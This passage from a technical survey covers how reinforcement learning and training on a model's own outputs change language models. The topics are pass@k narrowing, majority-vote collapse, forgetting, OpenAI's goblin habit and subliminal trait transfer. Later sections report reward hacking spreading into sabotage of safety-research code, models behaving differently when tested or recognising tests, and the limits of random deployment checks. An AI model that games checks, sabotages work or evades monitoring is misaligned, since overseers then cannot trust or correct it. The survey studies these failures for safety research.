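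Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
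| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On another mathematics benchmark, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that a trained version solved. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest elementary problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

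Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k. Those solutions contain reasoning steps that the weaker model might never produce, while a verifier can only check solutions the model has already produced.

Even in these data, the narrowing did not occur with every algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same test, and three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. With the algorithm in the table, most of the decline came after step 150. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the loss is in problems that the base model solves only rarely.

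Reinforcement learning's update rule can also reduce the variety of a model's correct answers. Suppose 20% of answers use one correct method, 10% use another, and 70% are wrong. Rejection sampling with a perfect verifier keeps the two methods in a ratio of 2 to 1. But a policy-gradient step, the usual update in reinforcement learning, boosts common correct answers more than rare ones. In a simple model with one adjustable log-weight per type of answer, small steps raise the ratio to about 14 to 1 by the time 99% of answers are correct. The rarer method's share falls from 10% to about 6.5%, even though it always receives the full reward.

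### The case for new abilities

Training a neural network on one problem changes its answers to others, so skills practised on easy problems may combine on harder ones. Selection may therefore lead to new answers, even though the reweighting formula, which treats each answer separately, cannot turn a probability of zero into a positive one.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests this by varying what a model learns before reinforcement learning. If the model had first learned the component skills separately, it still outperformed its pre-reinforcement-learning version at 512 attempts per problem. Without enough of these skills, the two versions performed equally well by 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) examines a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers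 and used solution structures it had not seen in training.

The choice of training problems matters too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on tasks that combine different skills improves performance on such tasks, while training on each skill separately brings little or no improvement. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems built from two parts raised a model's average accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the model would have solved the same problems before this training if given more attempts.

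*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' interpretation of pass@256. A noticeable fraction of the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Some of these may have been solvable all along, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256. In a second, more convincing experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in eight out of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. A fall in average pass@256 may therefore come from too much training on easy problems, and can hide gains on hard ones.

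Other recent evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 elementary problems that a model appeared to solve only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. However, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper calls a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged during training, along with many that training only strengthened. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised a small model's pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but Yue and colleagues' test would count the rise in pass@256 as evidence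 against that view.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which just 0–1% of the problems on two benchmarks could be solved only by the trained model, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also argues that all the evidence is observational, because nobody has supplied the content a model lacks and tested whether reinforcement learning then teaches it. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* comes close to such a test, but it studies skills in a controlled setting.

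Part of the dispute depends on how rare an ability must be before it counts as missing. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is 63%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time, which counts as making an existing ability more reliable under the pass@k test. If the problem takes 20 steps, the same training raises the model's success rate from about one in a million to 36%, which counts as a new ability under the same test.

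### Rewards from the model's own votes

If no verifier is available, a developer can sample several answers to each question and reward those that match the most common one. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as making a single answer as accurate as a majority vote.

As the first section showed, training on majority answers corrects errors on questions that the model usually gets right and reinforces them on the rest. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the same for reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result for questions with many possible answers, where the probability of the most likely answer tends to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% on 70 questions and 40% on 30 others, and each question has only one wrong answer. Training then raises accuracy from 54% to 70%, but the model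 can no longer answer the other 30 questions, however often it tries. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers and predicts, before training, which questions have an outcome that is still undecided.

Longer training can produce a worse failure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a model with 3 billion parameters that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. In two examples, its written reasoning reached the correct result, but it still answered 0 and received the full reward because all its sampled answers matched.

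*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to connections between questions. Rewarding an answer to one question also makes that answer more likely on others, and the effect grows with the number of questions. Competition between answers on each question separately cannot easily explain the collapse, because 0 would rarely have been the leading answer at the start. The paper cites earlier experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In its own tests, removing the direction of change that the questions share prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

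Majority votes can still train a model well when many of them are wrong. To explain this, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a batch of questions share a component. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel out, like the noisy verifier's random errors, but a reward for answering 0 pushes the model in the same direction on every question.

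## How training on a model's own outputs changes behaviour outside the trained task

Fine-tuning a language model on one task changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. This can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and carry habits learned on the task into unrelated conversations. Several experiments suggest that old skills survive better when a model trains on its own current outputs than when it imitates answers from elsewhere, although a model that keeps its old skills can still pick up strange habits.

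Researchers often measure how far training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the relative entropy of the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier. If the original model gives answer y to a prompt with probability p(y), and the new model gives it with probability q(y), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two models give every answer equally often, and KL(p‖q) is generally a different number.

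### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models taught a new task with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept far more of their old skills than models that reached the same performance on the task through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. SFT trains a model to imitate written answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models. GRPO samples a group of the model's own answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group. The researchers tried many training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

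Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one near the original model. Take the earlier example of a model that uses one correct method in 20% of its answers, a second correct method in 10%, and is wrong in the other 70%. Keeping only the right answers gives the two methods shares of 67% and 33%. For any model q that is always right,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to right answers) + ln(1/0.3).

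The first term is zero only if q keeps the original proportions, so the smallest possible divergence is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 nats. Demonstrations that use only the rarer method would also teach the model to always be right, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the nearest solution if each round fits the accepted answers almost completely and the available models form a suitable family. Neural networks generally do not form such a family. The training described in the previous section took small steps instead, which pushed the ratio between the two methods to about 14 to 1. A model that was always right and used the methods in that ratio would have a divergence of 1.41 nats, above the minimum but well below 2.30.

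Unlike SFT, GRPO uses the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with two other methods. Training only on the model's own right answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore did not explain why GRPO preserved old skills.

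The researchers also trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many solutions were equally good. The divergence KL(p‖q) on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments. When the training labels were made as close as possible to the original network's answers, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to stay close to the original model, but a developer who already knows a nearby solution can train the model to imitate it directly.

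*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a possible reason why SFT on ordinary demonstrations harms performance on earlier tasks even when the demonstrations are all correct. In the paper's linear model, SFT also fits the style of the demonstrations, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on those tasks.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage for GRPO in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The answers for SFT came from a model with 70 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

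| Trained task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Chen and colleagues found that removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty in their language-model and robot experiments. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO that does not score answers relative to a group. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little in most cases.

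Another of their comparisons, which is harder to explain, used one round of rejection sampling, with five answers to each question from the original model. In theory, the accepted answers come from the distribution closest to the original model's among those that are always right. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 for GRPO. It also diverged from the original nearly ten times as much as the GRPO model did. Two passes over a fixed set of answers had probably moved the model far from the distribution that produced them. In tests with Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting, so the data did not have to be fresh at every step.

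### When on-policy training still forgets

The KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than the digit experiment suggests. Its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' models and tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as models trained on elementary mathematics moved further from their starting point, and fell less in larger models.

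These studies usually measure divergence on the new task's prompts, but forgetting happens on other prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for answers scored between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts changes by at most the average of √(2 × KL) on those same prompts. A small divergence on chemistry questions therefore does not guarantee that scores on poetry prompts will stay about the same.

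Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle text and images on five reasoning tasks in sequence. With SFT, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 62.8% accuracy when tested on each task just after training on it, but only 40.3% when tested on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, its average fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, and with GSPO, a related algorithm, from 70.1% to 55.9%. Both reinforcement learning algorithms therefore lost less accuracy than SFT, but still more than 10 percentage points. The usual KL penalty, calculated on the current task, slowed learning without consistently raising final accuracy across model sizes.

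Luo and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy by finding the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks and penalising further changes to them. Accuracy then fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. When they instead protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, accuracy ended at 56.2%, barely better than with GSPO alone.

The strongest evidence against a special role for on-policy data comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026). Comparisons of GRPO and SFT change both the training objective and the source of the answers. Piskorz and colleagues kept the objective fixed by training a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every word, and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. At a low learning rate, average accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher,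 it fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the text made much less difference than the learning rate, and in the most detailed comparison the students forgot slightly less when trained on the teacher's text.

Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but their models then failed to reach the target accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues' students could learn well at a low rate, perhaps because a teacher's full set of probabilities contains more information than one written answer. On-policy data may therefore matter most when the training signal is too sparse for a model to learn well at a low rate. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their teachers stayed fixed. On-policy text did raise accuracy by 10–15% on a harder version of an arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

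On-policy self-distillation uses a teacher that is not fixed. The model answers a question, and the teacher, a copy of the model that also sees extra information such as a demonstration or feedback, supplies the target probabilities for each word. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report that models trained this way forget much less than models trained with SFT and can learn several skills in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO after training on one set of programming problems.

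Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, obtained the opposite result when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, but it fell back to 34% by the end of the sequence. Accuracy on tool use ended under 10%, far below the original model's. When the teacher's weights instead moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, the model collapsed after the third task. The model trained with GRPO improved less at first but outperformed the original model in every category by the end.

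Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a loop between student and teacher. A quirk in the student's writing passes into the teacher, which then rewards it at every word. In training on mathematics alone, they weakened this loop by updating the teacher only every ten steps. Competition accuracy was 55%, compared with 34% under continuous updating at a matched overall rate. The disagreement with the more favourable studies may come from longer task sequences, different teachers and, in the comparison with SFT, a weaker baseline.

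### The goblin metaphors

A model can do well on every standard test and still spread a habit that no test measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked for the cause.

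Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. From these shares we can calculate that goblins were about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for suitably nerdy answers. To audit that reward, the company compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward tended to be higher for answers with the creature words. This percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

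The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if the rate doubled from one in 100 Nerdy responses to one in 50, the rate in other responses might double from one in 7,800 to one in 3,900. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but other responses were so common that they still contained a third of all goblin mentions.

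OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. In this account, the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, developers reused some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the words from them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without the personality.

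These observations are consistent with the loop, but they do not separate its effect from that of the reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may have contributed. A reward can also spread a habit without any reuse of outputs, because the model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI could measure the loop's contribution by training two models with the same rewards and removing the creature examples from the fine-tuning data of only one, but it reports no such test.

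OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. Retiring it removed the instructions that brought out the habit most strongly, but did not retrain the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction against using those words to its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI gives no figures for how well these later measures worked.

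### How a small average change can hide a large one

The goblins are compatible with the evidence that on-policy training is conservative, because a rare habit can become much more common without moving the model far. Suppose a trait appears in 0.1% of the original model's responses and 1% of the new model's, and nothing else changes. Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

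The divergence is only about 0.007 nats in the direction Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, KL(p‖q). Moving a common trait from 50% to 58% of responses changes the distribution about as much as this tenfold rise. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI published neither the rates nor the divergence for its models.

The theorem in *TMS* does not rule out such a rise. If the divergence is 0.014 nats on every prompt, the theorem limits the change in any average score to √(2 × 0.014) ≈ 0.17. That limit is useful for a skill with 80% accuracy, but it would allow a trait to rise from 0.1% to 17% of responses.

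The change can also be concentrated on a few prompts. If the trait goes from 0.1% to 100% of responses on one prompt in 500 and nothing else changes, the average divergence is again ln(1,000)/500 ≈ 0.014 nats. A developer who looked only at the average could not distinguish this from a slight change on every prompt.

An explicit KL penalty helps only if it is strong compared with the reward for the trait. With a penalty of strength β, the RLHF formula from the previous section multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main experiments. At that value, if a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a bonus of only 0.12 for the trait raises its frequency from 0.1% to about 1%. Raising β to 0.5 would hold the trait at about 0.13%, but it would also slow learning on the task. A developer who knows about the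 bonus can avoid this trade-off by removing it. Otherwise, the developer has to count how often the trait appears in the model's responses. If the rate is 1%, a sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one with the trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out goblins because the word was visible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can also pass through data that does not appear to mention it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy named it about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model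 without the owl instruction had no such effect.

In a second experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with well-known bad associations. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none and the control models stayed below 1%.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can change a model's liking for owls. Suppose that its liking is a + b, that the numbers it writes depend only on a, and that both weights start at zero. Training a teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its liking rises by 0.2. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to match the teacher's numbers raises only a by 0.1, so its liking rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's, even though it trained only on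 numbers. If the student were built differently, so that its liking was b − a, training on the same numbers would reduce its liking.

Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if a teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights, then training the student for one small step on the teacher's outputs, for any inputs, cannot move it in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. The theorem does not cover long training or a teacher that differs only by an instruction, as in the owl experiment. It fits the finding that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Using a different base model is therefore one way to limit the spread of traits, but a developer who trains each model on its predecessor's outputs and starts from the same weights cannot do this. The experiments are also artificial, because each teacher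 had a strong trait and wrote all the fine-tuning data. With another model family, only some of the animal preferences passed on.

Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text can also affect what the student learns. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained English-speaking students to match its probabilities. Nearly all the students' responses switched to Spanish, except when the students wrote the training text themselves and training minimised KL(student‖teacher). The researchers suggest that the teacher also favours English when continuing English text, so this form of training does little to push the student towards Spanish. They did not test whether it would block a hidden trait such as the liking for owls.

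### From exploiting a check to wider misbehaviour

Reinforcement learning can change more than a model's verbal habits outside the trained task. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable.

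At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on separate tests of deception, cooperation with harmful requests and sabotage, though training had rewarded none of these behaviours. When asked in one test to help with software for safety research, the model deliberately weakened the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

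Three measures reduced the spread of misbehaviour beyond the trained tasks. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and safety training on more varied situations worked better than training on chats alone. In the third measure, inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think the model otherwise associates cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that the instruction breaks this association.

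This did not happen with the goblins, although OpenAI also rewarded mentions of them only under a special instruction. One possible reason is that the Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness but never mentioned creatures, so nothing in them marked goblins as specific to that personality. A verbal habit may also spread differently from behaviour with moral meaning. The Anthropic study cannot show how often ordinary training produces wider misbehaviour, because the researchers described the cheats to the model in advance and chose tasks where those cheats would work.

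## Safety arguments that assume a fixed distribution

Test results support a claim of safety only if the tests resemble how the model is later used. After ordinary safety training, the model in the Anthropic study misbehaved mainly on longer tasks with tools, so a developer who tested it only with chat-style prompts might have called it safe. Other safety arguments use inductive bias, the kinds of solution that training tends to find, to predict a model's goals. Feedback loops can undermine both kinds of argument.

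### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model handles 3,000 random test cases without a failure. A model that fails in a share p of cases has a probability of (1 − p)^3,000 of achieving this, which is roughly e^(−3,000p). This probability falls to 5% when

p = ln 20 / 3,000 ≈ 0.001.

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

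The calculation assumes that test and deployment cases come from the same distribution, that the test cases are independent, and that the model does not change after the test. If 1% of deployment cases are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on all of them, the failure rate could be 1.1%.

The training data do not enter this calculation. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed what this means for safety. Paul Christiano had proposed a system that learns a large set of background assumptions and predicts what people would forecast if they could consult those assumptions. Christiano argued that this would let the model train and work on the same distribution. Hubinger thought the real advantage was that people could check any of the model's answers and choose at random which to check. Shah asked how this differed from ordinary testing on held-out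 data.

A match between training and test data mainly concerns capability, because it helps the model score well. Without it, the model would probably do badly on the test, and the developer would not deploy it. A match between test and deployment data supports the claim of safety, because it makes the test score a guide to how the model will behave in use.

A developer can therefore measure a model's failure rate even if the model trained on its own outputs. The classifier described in the first section gets 30% of photographs wrong but scores perfectly against its own labels. If people label 3,000 random photographs from its deployment, they will find about 900 mistakes.

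### Random checks during deployment

Drawing test cases from deployment makes the test distribution match the deployment distribution. Suppose that after each of a million answers, the operator uses a random draw to decide whether to check it, with a 0.3% chance of a check. If the model fails 1,000 times, the chance that no check catches a failure is 0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%. If the checks find nothing, the operator can again conclude with 95% confidence that there were at most about 1,000 failures. Because the randomness comes from the draw, this bound holds even if the cases depend on one another, the population reacts to the model, or the model changes along the way. But it covers only those million answers, not what the model does afterwards.

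Random checks give little protection against rare catastrophes. If one answer in the million causes a disaster, the operator has only a 0.3% chance of checking it. If failures are more frequent, the operator will eventually catch one, but on average not until about the 333rd.

A model might also behave differently when tested. Shah's example was a model that gives sensible forecasts of COVID cases until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number too hard to factor at present, and then predicts a billion cases. Tests before then would find nothing wrong. Random checks afterwards could reveal the change if the model cannot predict which answers people will check. Hubinger thought it would not be very difficult to make the checks truly random, and argued that a deceptive model has less freedom if people check its answers at random than if they simply trust them.

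The limit only covers failures that the checkers recognise. If they miss half of all failures at random, 3,000 checks that find no failures put an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. If they never recognise one kind of failure, the checks set no limit on how often it happens.

Hubinger also wanted to allow checks in which the model justifies its answer and a person decides whether the justification is convincing. This could let people check answers they could not easily work out themselves. Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only by true claims. If the developer also trained the model on these verdicts, training could favour whatever false justifications people accept, as with the earlier verifier that always accepted one kind of mistake.

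### Using the same test again

The 0.1% limit applies only if the developer chose the model without using the test results. Developers often test a model, fix its failures and test it again on the same cases. Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases, and the developer makes it memorise the right answers to the 300 test cases it got wrong. It will then pass the whole test but still fail on about 10% of new cases.

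Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a common way of building classifiers can have a similar effect without memorising test cases. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier that added up 500 of these attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation, scored over 63% on the held-out set.

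We can calculate this figure from the selection rule. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass by luck. Their correlations on the held-out set average 1.525 standard deviations in the right direction, or 0.01525. Adding up 500 attributes shifts the total by 500 × 0.01525 ≈ 7.6 towards the right answer. The total varies randomly with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4, so it gives the right answer about 63% of the time. On fresh data there is no shift, so the accuracy is 50%.

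Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the Thresholdout algorithm, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out set. If the training and held-out results are close, it returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented overfitting to the held-out set. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes truly informative, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

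Another approach is to count the models that the developer could have ended up with. Suppose she submits up to 20 versions of a model, learns only whether each one passes all 3,000 cases, and stops at the first pass. Every result before the pass is a failure, so she could have ended up with only 20 different models. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to ln(20/0.05)/3,000 ≈ 0.2%. If she can read the individual failures, far more models are possible, and the limit may become too high to be useful.

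*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of counting to AI agents that do machine-learning research. In one experiment, an agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best on a validation set. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 attempts, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh model to set a new best. Agents with this limited feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

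Reusing a test set often does less harm in practice than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One likely reason, mentioned in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark often make similar predictions. This leaves fewer chance differences between them to exploit.

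The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied also overfitted little in ordinary use. But when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A developer under pressure to pass a safety test may be closer to this second situation.

The reassuring evidence also supports comparisons between models more than absolute scores. When researchers repeated vision benchmarks with fresh data, accuracy changed, but the models' relative progress largely persisted. This is enough to choose the best model, but a safety argument depends on the actual failure rate.

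### Models that keep learning after the test

Today's large language models usually keep the same weights between official updates, so a test stays relevant until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

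The assistant could change in several ways without anyone attacking the system. It could learn how to exploit software flaws from legitimate security researchers, which would make earlier tests of its capabilities out of date. It could also become less willing to refuse requests. If most users who object to a refusal have a good reason, training on user satisfaction will teach the assistant to give in, and it may then give in to malicious users too. Finally, it could learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

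One proposal in the article is to limit how far the model may move from the tested version before it must be retested. A limit strict enough to guarantee safety by itself would allow almost no learning. Suppose testing shows that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the operator wants to keep it below 0.2%. The theorem from the last section, which limits the change in an average score to √(2 × KL), would guarantee this only if the KL divergence on deployment prompts stayed below 0.0000005 nats. In that section's example, a tenfold rise in a rare trait took 0.014 nats, 28,000 times as much. The operator can use a looser limit to decide when to retest, but still has to run the test.

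In her 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually and that a learning model could overfit to them. She suggests classifiers that monitor the model during deployment, and metamorphic tests, which check a relation that should hold even when the right answers change. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever those laws currently are. She adds that these methods are probably not enough and that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

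The Oxford article acknowledges that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale, and its author thinks this is still fairly far off. But ordinary fine-tuning already raises a weaker version of the problem. Chan cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training, so a developer who fine-tunes a model after testing it needs to test it again.

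### From inductive bias to behaviour

Even unlimited testing on one distribution cannot show how a model behaves in situations that never occur in it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The string "abaa" cannot begin such a sequence, so the test loss does not depend on how the model continues it. Given such strings, the model still made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time. Two other models, trained with additional helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but succeeded at very different rates. The researchers attribute the original model's ability to inductive bias.

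If we knew the inductive bias of a training method, we might be able to predict this kind of behaviour. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove an exact result for linear classifiers. Multiply each example's features by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result xₙ. A classifier with weights w is then right about the example when w·xₙ is positive. The theorem assumes that:

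- the data set is fixed, and some w classifies every example correctly;
- the loss is smooth and falls towards zero exponentially as w·xₙ grows, as the standard logistic loss does;
- gradient descent uses a fixed and sufficiently small step size.

Then, from any starting weights,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps, ŵ is the shortest vector for which ŵ·xₙ is at least 1 for every example, and ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example.

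This happens because each example's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−w·xₙ). As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary affect them far more than the rest do, and eventually those examples alone determine the direction. For almost all data sets, the distance to the final direction shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

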